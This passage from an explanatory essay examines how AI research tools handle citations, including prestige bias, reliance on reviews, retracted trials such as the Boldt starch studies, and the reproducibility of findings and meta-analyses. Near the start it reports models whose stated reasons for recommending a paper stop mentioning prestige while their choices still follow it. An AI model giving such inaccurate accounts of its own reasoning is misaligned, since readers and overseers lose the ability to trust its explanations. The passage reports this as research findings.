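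The changes also didn't consistently favour prestige. After the swap, only 40.9% went towards the paper with more prestigious details. When the researchers instead inflated the details of a middling paper, 68.2% went towards that paper, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it slightly less often than chance would predict.

They found that when models were strongly instructed to ignore prestige, the share of explanations that mentioned it fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A model's stated reason for choosing a paper is therefore weak evidence of its actual reason, even if the log records the stated reason accurately.

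Other evidence is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that models preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones, but that the papers they chose had fewer citations than the field's key literature. Yin's team found that in published papers containing invented references, the real references also leaned more towards prominent authors than those in similar papers. This suggests AI tools are already influencing which real work authors cite.

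### Reviews in place of trials, and lost disagreement

Prominent papers can be far from the data, as the four reviews in Greenberg's network were. For *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had early versions of OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools write surveys of language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. The tools relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries rather than original sources. The test was small, the tools have since changed, and the three researchers did the rating themselves.

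Users can sometimes prevent this by asking for primary research. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, asked three deep research tools for research articles on a prompting technique and told them not to use reviews. In three runs each, ChatGPT and Claude cited no reviews, while Gemini cited three to eight per run. Only 3 of the 157 papers that the tools cited appeared in all nine runs, so the sources behind a claim can also depend on which tool someone uses and when.

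Neither test measured how often a system cites a review for the result of a single trial. The closest figure is for human authors, who do this in roughly 5% of quotations in medical articles.

A system can also lose disagreement between studies before it writes anything. Xiao and colleagues gave a public deep research agent the same documents in two orders, with either supporting or opposing evidence first. They scored each document from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it), and the average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the orders. On medical questions, where two smaller models read up to four studies each, the difference was 0.24.

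These figures describe what the systems read, not what they concluded, and an ordinary search engine is unlikely to sort results so neatly by direction. But an agent that reads only one side could write a report in which every citation is accurate and the conclusion is wrong. The audit by Yu and colleagues can't show how often finished reports hide disagreement, because it counted neglected contradictions together with over-reliance on one source.

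### When a review is enough

Citing a good review is often better than citing primary studies, because a systematic review searches for all the relevant trials, whereas a writer who picks individual studies may remember only those that agree. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives an example from its author's own talks on children's language problems. The author used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence, but for a year or two left out a fourth with very different results, despite having collaborated with its researchers. The author noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

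A *BMJ* editorial linked to Greenberg's study argued instead that researchers should go back to the primary studies they cite to check that later interpretations are valid, according to EASE's *Journals should police citations* (2009), a summary from an association of science editors. The two positions are compatible because they guard against different errors. Reading a trial shows whether the review reported it correctly, while a systematic review helps show whether the writer has the right trials.

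Greenberg doesn't object to reviews in general either, and treats citing one as amplifying a belief only when authors use it to support experimental results that other papers reported.

A review is therefore enough when the claim is about the literature as a whole and the review shows its evidence. "Across twelve trials in intensive care, the risk of death within 90 days was about 15% lower with Drug D" can cite the meta-analysis, provided that it describes its search for trials and gives the results of each one. A reader can then continue to the data. A review that only asserts the result is no better than the 2018 editorial, though it may be acceptable for background that doesn't affect the conclusion.

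A claim about one trial should cite that trial. If a synthesis states that the largest trial of Drug D found no benefit in patients over 80, the reader needs that trial's own report, because a review may have shortened or misread the result. A claim that several reviews agree should come with a comparison of the studies they include, since three reviews of the same twelve trials rest on the same evidence. When a claim will decide treatment, someone should check the trial reports even if the review is excellent, because a journal may have retracted one of them after the review came out.

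## Is the source still valid? Retracted results in AI syntheses

A reader needs to check only once that a source exists and supports a claim, because a published paper's title and wording normally stay the same. But the paper's standing can change at any time. A journal may retract a trial years after a meta-analysis pooled its results, and the sentence citing the meta-analysis will look the same.

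### Retractions, corrections and expressions of concern

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), defines a retraction as a notice to readers not to rely on a paper's findings because its content or data are seriously flawed. The flaws may result from fraud, carelessness or an honest mistake. A retraction differs from a correction, which fixes an error in a paper whose other content still stands.

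An expression of concern is a notice, usually from an editor, that a paper may have problems. Some publishers use it only until they can issue a correction or a retraction. Others leave it in place permanently when they can't resolve the problem and lack grounds for a retraction. In rare cases, for instance under a court order, a publisher removes the full text and keeps only the bibliographic record.

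A retraction doesn't prove that a finding is false. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, point out that journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations, which can leave the findings intact. If a team publishes its trial of Drug D twice and a journal retracts the second copy, the data are no less reliable. Some of the retractions over fabricated references may also leave the findings intact. A synthesis should therefore include the reason for a retraction as well as the label.

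### How a notice travels, and where it gets lost

The journal's publisher normally issues a retraction notice as a separate document. NISO recommends, but does not require, that publishers add "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice to each other, and keep the notice free to read. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "Retracted".

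The publisher should also send the new status, in machine-readable form, to services that hold a record of the paper, such as Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly works, and PubMed, which marks the records of retracted papers. Retraction Watch, a blog that reports on retractions, compiles its own database by hand, and Crossref distributes it as a file. Search engines and AI tools receive retraction data from these sources only if their developers have set up the connection.

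Information about a retraction can get lost at every stage. Some publishers give the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, or delete the paper's record instead of updating it, which makes it harder for software to find the paper's status. Others take down the web version of a retracted article but leave the PDF. For legal reasons, publishers can't always mention a finding of misconduct, and NISO warns that people and machines may take the omission to mean that there was none.

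The databases also have gaps. Thelwall and colleagues merged Retraction Watch's list with that of Scopus, a large commercial index, and found some papers listed under different DOIs or titles. For example, one database might have turned a Greek β into "i2". Software that matches papers by title would miss such a retraction. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not call its database comprehensive. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Oransky thinks a complete one would take more resources than anyone has, because accurate entries require manual work.

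Even when every database carries a retraction notice, someone reading a paper that cites the retracted work may not learn of it. Only about 5% of citations to retracted publications acknowledge the retraction, according to a presentation by the librarian Bakker (2025), *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*.

### How a retracted result gets laundered

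A retracted result is laundered when it survives in later papers, reviews or AI answers that no longer show where it came from, even if nobody intends it. Suppose one of the twelve trials of Drug D reported a risk ratio of 0.50, and the journal retracts the paper because the researchers had invented patients. The result can survive by at least four routes.

Other papers may have cited the trial in good faith before its retraction, and they still report its result. A writer who now cites one of those papers can repeat the result without citing the trial, so checking the new reference list won't reveal any retracted work.

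The meta-analysis has also absorbed the trial's data, which are harder to see there because the pooled figure belongs to no single trial. A meta-analysis averages the logarithms of the risk ratios and gives each trial a weight. If the retracted trial had 15% of the weight, the other eleven trials give:

(ln 0.85 − 0.15 × ln 0.50) / 0.85 ≈ −0.069

This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.93. With less data, the 95% confidence interval widens from 0.74–0.98 to about 0.80–1.09, so it includes 1. If 20 in 100 patients die without the drug, the estimated benefit falls from three deaths prevented per 100 patients to about one, and there may be no benefit.

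Retracted results can also enter a synthesis through copies. A preprint, a version in a university repository or a PDF on an author's website may carry no retraction notice, because the publisher doesn't control it and may not know it exists. A deep research agent that can't get past the journal's paywall is quite likely to fetch one of these copies. The text may be identical to the retracted article's, in which case a support check will pass.

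Finally, the result may be in a model's training data, from the trial report or from papers that repeated it. A later retraction doesn't change the trained model, and an answer that draws on this material may have no citation to check.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Human reviewers were passing on retracted results long before AI tools arrived. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this in medicine through a project called VITALITY, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They took 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database and searched the 82,398 citations to those trials for systematic reviews that had pooled the trials' data. They found 847 such reviews, which drew on 312 of the trials.

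Two groups of trained volunteers independently extracted the numbers behind each meta-analysis. The researchers first reproduced the published figure to within 0.01 for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
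| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

Most meta-analyses held up when their retracted trials were removed, and typically only one trial had been retracted. The effect was more likely to change direction in a meta-analysis of 10 studies than in one of 20 or more. In 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every included trial had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence.

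These percentages may overstate the harm from the bad data. Removing a sound trial also changes some results, especially in small meta-analyses, and the study didn't measure how often. Comparing trials retracted for data problems with those retracted for other reasons might have helped. But the paper's three percentages for the other reasons, and their confidence intervals, are identical to those for an unrelated subgroup, probably because of a copying error.

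Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Those reviewers could have found the retraction with a database lookup. The other 523 came out before any of their trials were retracted, so no check at the time of writing would have helped.

That split reflects how slow retraction is. The median delay between a trial's publication and its retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted. A smaller study by Possamai and colleagues, summarised by GPnotebook, also found that journals mostly retracted the studies after the review had appeared. Excluding the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

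Xu and colleagues also traced the most seriously affected results into medical guidelines. The results came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews, though this doesn't mean that all 157 gave bad advice. One of the reviews compared two drugs against nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials, 16 of which were retracted, patients on droperidol had a higher risk of nausea, with a risk ratio of 1.36. In the three remaining trials, the risk ratio was 0.94, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use this result. However, it stated that meta-analyses had established the safety of such drugs, and all eight of the review's trials on dizziness with droperidol have been retracted.

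Reviewers usually don't go back and correct work that relied on suspect studies. Avenell and colleagues examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited a group of suspect trial reports (*Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, abstract). They judged that the findings of 13 guidelines and reviews would probably change without the suspect reports. By 2018, only one of the 68 publications appeared to have been reassessed.

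### Joachim Boldt and the starch trials

Doctors infuse fluids containing hydroxyethyl starch to restore blood volume in critically ill patients. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist who was one of the most prolific researchers on the subject, now has the most retractions of any author on Retraction Watch's leaderboard.

In 2009 Zarychanski and colleagues published a review of starch trials in *Open Medicine* that included seven studies with Boldt as an author. After another journal retracted one of Boldt's papers, the editors added a warning to the title of the review, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, to treat it with extreme caution until the researchers publish a new analysis. NISO later recommended that publishers inform those responsible for works that rely on a retracted paper.

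Four years later, Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues (2013) published a new analysis, *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury*, comparing starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. They calculated the risk of death with and without Boldt's seven trials.

| | All trials | Without Boldt's seven trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with data on deaths | 35 | 28 |
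| Patients | 10,880 | 10,290 |
| Risk ratio for death with starch | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.00 to 1.14 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | 12 | 15 |

Leaving out Boldt's seven trials raised the estimate only slightly, because they included just 590 patients. The rise shows that his trials had made starch look safer than the others did. The lower end of the interval moved from 1.00, where the data are just compatible with no effect, to 1.02. Zarychanski and colleagues concluded that starch was associated with a significantly higher risk of death, and that safety concerns ruled out its use for this purpose. They also left Boldt's trials out of the kidney analyses, in which starch raised the risk of renal failure by 27%.

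Zarychanski and colleagues excluded seven trials from their meta-analysis because they no longer trusted the investigator. The abstract states that journals had retracted "subsequent research" by the same investigator. It doesn't describe the seven trials themselves as retracted, although people often do. If they weren't retracted, checking each trial for a retraction would have found nothing wrong.

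### What AI tools do with retracted papers

Some researchers have asked AI systems about a paper or topic to see whether the systems would warn of a retraction unprompted, while others have asked outright whether a paper was retracted.

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini would mention retractions or errors without being asked. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of online attention, reasoning that the model was most likely to have learned about well-known cases. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had drawn corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The model rated each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the papers scored between three stars ("internationally excellent")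 and four ("world leading"). Only eight of the papers had first drawn serious concerns after the model's training data ended, so outdated training data can't explain the result.

Thelwall told Sneha Khedkar for *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the researchers didn't ask about retraction because ordinary users wouldn't. The computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, who was not convinced by the method, argued in Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* that people also struggle to tell whether a paper is retracted, because journals and universities are reluctant to mark retractions properly.

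The test accidentally included two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model gave them averages of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. This supports the idea that marking retractions matters. However, the model may have recognised the notices, or it may have rated the papers low only because there was no research to rate.

Thelwall and colleagues also drew 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1% were that the claim was false. Some of these claims may be true on other evidence. But the model also endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah that rested solely on a forged fossil, from a paper the journal had retracted in 2012. Its answers about COVID-19 were more cautious, perhaps because its developer had added safeguards or because its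 training data included many corrections.

Tools that search the literature could check whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 most didn't. Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. In June 2025 the magazine's journalists put questions based on the same papers to four tools advertised for research. Elicit used 5 of the 21 retracted papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions. These tests can't show how often this happens in general, because they covered one narrow subject and the questions were based on the retracted papers themselves.

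The most detailed test of such tools is by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones, and gave nine free tools five tasks for each:

- give an overview of the paper's topic, working from keywords
- list relevant articles on the topic
- summarise the paper
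- state whether it is retracted
- explain why

A tool failed the overview if it included the retracted paper without a warning. Vague wording such as "heavily criticised" also counted as a failure.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Topics where a retracted paper appeared without warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
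| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

Only the bottom three tools were built for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of them rely on databases that their developers don't regularly synchronise with PubMed or Crossref. A low number in the last column isn't necessarily a sign of care, because a tool that never finds the retracted paper also scores low. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little.

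An author might instead paste a reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers are retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues tried this with 21 chatbots, as Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports. Their list of 132 papers included 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 intact ones by Boldt, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by the namesakes, so Boldt's reputation probably accounts for some of the false flags. Such a flag is wrong about the paper's status, but as a reason for caution it resembles the judgement that Zarychanski and colleagues made. The chatbots' answers don't distinguish between the two.

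Models that work from memory alone do worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would predict fewer than one, so the training data clearly held some information about retractions. But the models couldn't reliably retrieve it from a title and abstract.

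Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the details it gave were unreliable. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, which the official notice doesn't mention. False alarms were rare, at 55 among about 49,000 usable answers on sound papers, but some included an invented retraction notice with a journal and reasons. The set of sound papers mistakenly included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" in front of its title. When the models received the full text, they got eight of nine verdicts on these papers right. NISO recommends this prefix, and it works on models as long as it is in the text they read.

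All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tools were free versions. A late-2026 agent that searches the web and opens the publisher's page may do far better.

### What vendors have changed

Consensus made the clearest improvement. Christian Salem, a cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that until recently the company lacked good retraction data. It now combines data from publishers, aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. Consensus cited 5 of the 21 retracted papers in an August 2025 repeat of the magazine's test, down from 18.

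Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, flags as retracted, and in September 2025 it was still adding other sources of retraction data. At the time, Ai2 told the magazine that its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said only that it does not claim to be completely accurate. OpenAI didn't comment on the findings about ChatGPT.

Labenbacher and colleagues think that research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, but that a general chatbot may need to discuss them, for instance when a user asks about the history of a scandal. Because developers can't remove a retracted finding from a trained model, Labenbacher's group recommends checking each answer against Crossref or PubMed before the user sees it. This would catch retracted papers that the answer cites, but not claims that the model makes from memory without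 a reference.

### What a list of retractions misses

A retraction lookup checks only the paper that the synthesis cites, which may be an unretracted review that includes a retracted trial. Xu and colleagues excluded retracted reviews, so all 847 of theirs would pass. A tool that checks only the Drug D meta-analysis would report no problem. It would also have to check the twelve trials, and if the synthesis cites a review of reviews, it would have to check each underlying review and its trials. This is feasible when a review lists its included trials with DOIs or PubMed identifiers.

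To correct the claim after finding the retracted trial, someone still has to recalculate the result, as in the Drug D example, and that requires each trial's data. Xu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce 193 meta-analyses, often because the reported data or methods were incomplete.

Fraudulent papers that nobody has retracted are a harder problem. Of the 1,330 trials that Xu and colleagues studied, 172 came from paper mills, but these are only the ones that journals identified and dealt with. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary in the *BMJ* on the VITALITY study, calls retractions the tip of a much larger iceberg. A retraction lookup finds nothing during the months or years between publication and retraction, and it will never find anything for papers that no journal investigates.

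Evidence can also mislead when there are no grounds for retraction, and such cases do not appear on retraction lists. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* describes a trial of starch in 174 patients with severe sepsis. The published report found no significant differences between the groups, but its authors had published outcomes selectively, and the fuller data given to the US drug regulator raised doubts about that finding.

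### Guarding reviews against fraudulent papers

AI tools may make the problem worse by making convincing fake papers easy to produce. In their *Nature* comment *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) argue that many current approaches to AI-assisted reviewing won't be enough to keep evidence syntheses reliable.

They propose replacing one-off reviews with living evidence databases, which would continuously collect and screen studies on a subject, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results. AI would do much of the work under human oversight. If a journal retracted the Drug D trial on a Monday, the database could show 0.93 instead of 0.85 that week. *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* (2025), a blog post by one of the comment's authors, suggests a federated network of such databases, some run by governments, because somebody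 could erase a single central repository. Each database would also need to log what it removed and why, so that a reader who saw 0.85 last month and 0.93 today could tell whether the evidence had changed or someone had made a mistake.

Such a database can remove only the papers that someone has identified as compromised. Reynolds and colleagues hope that AI can also help identify them, but a simple version of the idea fails badly. Thelwall asked the three open models whether thousands of published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Depending on the model and the journal, they answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of the articles. A spot check of 30 articles found two plausible cases, both too complex for Thelwall to be sure about. A filter that rejects most of the literature can't protect a review, though stronger models with better instructions may be more discriminating.

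Reviewers might instead look for warning signs. Only 19% of the retracted trials in the VITALITY study had publicly registered plans, and only 28% had a data availability statement. A reviewer could therefore give less weight to an unregistered trial without shared data. This would also penalise honest researchers, particularly those who ran trials before registration became common, and the VITALITY figures don't show how many sound trials would fail the same test.

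Oransky and others want publishers to give AI tools more context, such as peer reviews and critiques from PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published papers. A user of such a tool could then see that a trial is in good standing but that several people have questioned its data. Synthesis writers can act on such doubts without proving fraud. Zarychanski and colleagues published their mortality estimate both with the suspect Boldt trials (1.07) and without them (1.09), so readers can choose based on whether they trust Boldt.

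## Would the result come out again? Reproducibility of findings and of syntheses

A paper can report a result that was partly luck even if no journal has retracted it and nobody suspects fraud. Finding out requires repeating the study. A reader can also ask whether repeating the synthesis would give the same result. People use "reproducible" for both, but they are separate questions. Twelve sound trials of Drug D could agree with each other while two review teams, or two runs of the same AI agent, pick different trials from the literature. An agent could also write the same sentence in a hundred runs about a finding that no other laboratory can reproduce.

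### Three ways to repeat a study

The largest recent test of published findings is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in which 865 researchers examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results and distinguishes three tests. One of them, robustness, is a test of whether a finding depends on choices that the original analysts could reasonably have made differently.

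| Test | Data | Analysis | Result in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness | Same | Other reasonable choices | 74% of reanalyses of 100 papers reached the original conclusion |
| Replicability | New | Same question | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

The reproducibility figure covers only papers whose data the researchers could get, and data were available for 24% of the 600 papers they assessed. When a paper's original data and code were both available, 91% of attempts produced at least approximately the same result, compared with 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records.

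The robustness figure also makes the results look more consistent than they were. At least five analysts worked independently on each paper, and only 34% of their results fell within a narrow margin of the original effect. Most analysts agreed that there was an effect but not on how large it was, which matters when a synthesis quotes the size.

### How often findings replicate

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the best-known replication project, which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Despite the paper's title, the project tested replicability, because it collected new data. The replications used the original materials where available and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects.

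Replication was harder in preclinical cancer biology, which uses cells and animals to look for treatments worth testing in people. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team completed 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the size of an effect were public for only 4 of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* gives the results of the completed experiments, and nobody knows how the other 143 would have turned out.

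SCORE's replications covered a wider range of fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

| Project | Replications that were statistically significant, as the original was | Size of the effect in the replications |
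|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 36% | Half the original |
| Preclinical cancer biology | 43% | Median 85% smaller |
| SCORE | 49% | Median correlation of 0.10, against 0.25 |

The cancer figure covers 97 positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the replications of these effects should have been statistically significant. Original findings of no effect replicated more often, in 11 of 15 cases.

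Replications found smaller effects partly because journals mostly publish significant results and SCORE picked only positive claims to replicate. A trial of Drug D with 1,000 patients in each group, like the one in the double-counting example, shows a significant benefit only if its estimated risk ratio is below about 0.83. If the true risk ratio is 0.93, every trial of that size with a significant benefit exaggerates it, reporting at least 17% fewer deaths when the real reduction is 7%. A second trial would probably find a smaller effect, even if both teams did everything right.

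A failed replication is weaker evidence against the original finding than it seems. The finding may be a fluke, but it may also hold only under narrower conditions than its authors assumed, or the second team may have made a mistake.

"Replicated" also has no agreed meaning. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest measure required the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval. The most lenient pooled the original data with the new data, so the original result influenced whether the replication counted as a success.

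### What a perfect path to a weak finding is worth

Suppose a synthesis cites a single psychology experiment and reports it accurately. The data are public and the paper is in good standing. A reader can trace the claim to its source, but experiments of this kind replicate about half the time or less.

Syntheses often build on several findings at once, which raises the risk that at least one will not replicate. If an argument needs three findings, each with an independent 49% chance of replicating, all three would replicate only about 12% of the time. Checking the three citations one by one will not reveal this problem.

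These rates don't apply directly to the Drug D meta-analysis, because none of the projects repeated large clinical trials and a meta-analysis of twelve trials already contains roughly eleven replications. But pooling doesn't correct a bias that the trials share. If journals published the trials that found a benefit and rejected those that didn't, the pooled figure would be too favourable and its confidence interval misleadingly narrow.

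### Replication status beside each citation

A synthesis could give the replication status of each finding next to its citation, as some tools now flag retractions. A reader who saw that the original study found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication found 0.10 would rely on the finding less.

For most citations, the entry would be "no replication found", which readers could easily take as a criticism, although it only means that nobody has tried. SCORE, a programme that began in 2019, considered 1,500 papers eligible for replication, and its researchers completed attempts for 164 of them.

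Deciding which later studies count as replications also takes judgement. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered. If the results differ, people will argue about whether the new study was a replication.

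Predictions might fill the gaps. In SCORE, human forecasts collected by two methods were right about replication outcomes 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective. Newer language models may do better, but an AI-written synthesis shouldn't include its own estimate of whether a finding will replicate until someone has tested such estimates against new replications.

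The programme's researchers also found that reproducibility, replicability and other measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a single score would be misleading. It seems better to report whether anyone has tried to reproduce or replicate a finding, what effect they found, and where to read about it. That would be worth doing for the few claims that a conclusion depends on, but probably not for every reference.

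### How well human reviews reproduce

Human reviews can give different results when repeated, and AI syntheses have the same problem. Researchers have tried to repeat each stage of published systematic reviews.

| What the researchers repeated | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Database searches | 453 searches from 100 reviews | 47 returned a number of records within 10% of the original |
| Selection of studies | A quarter of the records for one review | 13 of the 17 studies they chose were in the original review |
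| Selection, extraction and calculation | 10 well-reported meta-analyses | 2 came within 10% of the original at first, and 5 after corrections |
| Calculation alone | 121 meta-analyses | 104 came within 10% of the original |

In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023) found that only one of 100 reviews was fully reproducible. Most of the failures were due to poor reporting. Twenty-three reviews gave no search strategy, fewer than a quarter of the searches had an exact date, and more than half did not fully identify the database and the platform used to search it. Many reviews also left out the number of records found, so there was no count to compare with a repeated search. Of the 88 searches that could be compared, 47 came within 10% of the reported number, but six differed by more than 1,000%.

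Good reporting does not ensure that a systematic review's searches can be reproduced. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) started with 300 reviews and kept the ten that reported their searches, studies and data well enough to repeat. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, reran the searches, and about half of the reruns still differed from the originals by more than 10%.

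Two other researchers then screened the articles, extracted the numbers and calculated the results without seeing what the original reviewers had found. Eight of the ten meta-analyses differed by more than 10% in the pooled estimate or in the width of its confidence interval. Some of the discrepancies were the replicators' mistakes. Five remained after corrections, mainly because the original reviewers had described their methods unclearly or extracted data wrongly. Only one meta-analysis changed direction or statistical significance at first, and none did after the corrections. This is encouraging, but ten reviews are far too few to be conclusive.

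Selecting the studies seems to be the least stable step. Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021), in *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, redid part of a review of omega-3 fatty acids for patients with kidney disease. They included four articles that the original reviewers had not, and excluded four that the reviewers had included. They could not explain any of the eight disagreements. For the studies that both teams included, all the extracted numbers for the main outcomes matched.

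The calculation is the most reproducible step in a synthesis. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried to recalculate 121 meta-analyses from the numbers in the reviews. Ten lacked usable data and seven gave results that differed by more than 10%, but none of the differences would have changed a conclusion. The researchers had asked 118 authors for data or code, and 22 sent some.

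But Nguyen and colleagues did not check the numbers against the original trials, so a result based on a reviewer's copying error would still have reproduced. Such errors are common. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a study that checked two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an extraction error. In another study, half of 42 reviews contained errors, though none affected the review's conclusions.

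Hamilton and colleagues cite a less reassuring test, a repeat of eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. It found that the original reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. Correcting these and other errors reversed the statistical significance of 4 of the 16 meta-analyses.

### Why two AI runs differ

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any word. Fu and Schneider (2025) write in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications* that runs also differ because large models run on many machines at once, and it is hard to make all of them use the same random numbers. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it.

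In a deep research agent, a small difference can grow because the agent plans its next search from what it has read, and a changed word in a query can bring up a different paper. If an agent makes 50 choices during a run and has a 98% chance of making each one the same way next time, the chance that all 50 come out the same is about 36%.

Romanov and Niederer's runs had very few papers in common, but some of that difference may come from comparing different tools, not just different runs. The low overlap also tells us little about whether the conclusions agree, since two reports can cite different papers and reach the same conclusion, just as Hamilton's replicators found different records and mostly reached the same result.

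Models also change over time. Fu and Schneider call this drift and explain that providers continuously update the models they host. An author might get consistent results on the day of submission, but a peer reviewer who tries the same prompt months later might get different ones.

The literature an agent searches changes too. Indexes add new papers, which a rerun ought to find, but they also add old papers late and revise existing records. A date limit excludes the new papers but can't restore the index to its earlier state. Pieper and colleagues note that Google Scholar can't return reproducible results.

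### Agreement between AI and completed reviews

Developers usually test AI screening and extraction by comparing the output with a completed human review. In Moghaddam and Alipour's examples, the results vary widely by task. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025) describes the evidence at that time as promising for screening abstracts and unclear for screening full articles.

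*An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* covered 220 reviews. Two people checked 1,075 data fields extracted from 25 of them and found 92.8% accurate. Accuracy was 90.2% for the number of studies, 96.7% for the sample size, 94.6% for the effect estimate and 91.3% for the confidence interval.

A record is usable only if all four fields are right. At those rates, that would happen for about 75% of the reviews if the errors were independent. The real share may be higher, because errors probably cluster in badly reported papers. Human extraction is also far from perfect, but the human figures above count errors per trial or per review, so we can't tell from them whether this review did better or worse than people would have.

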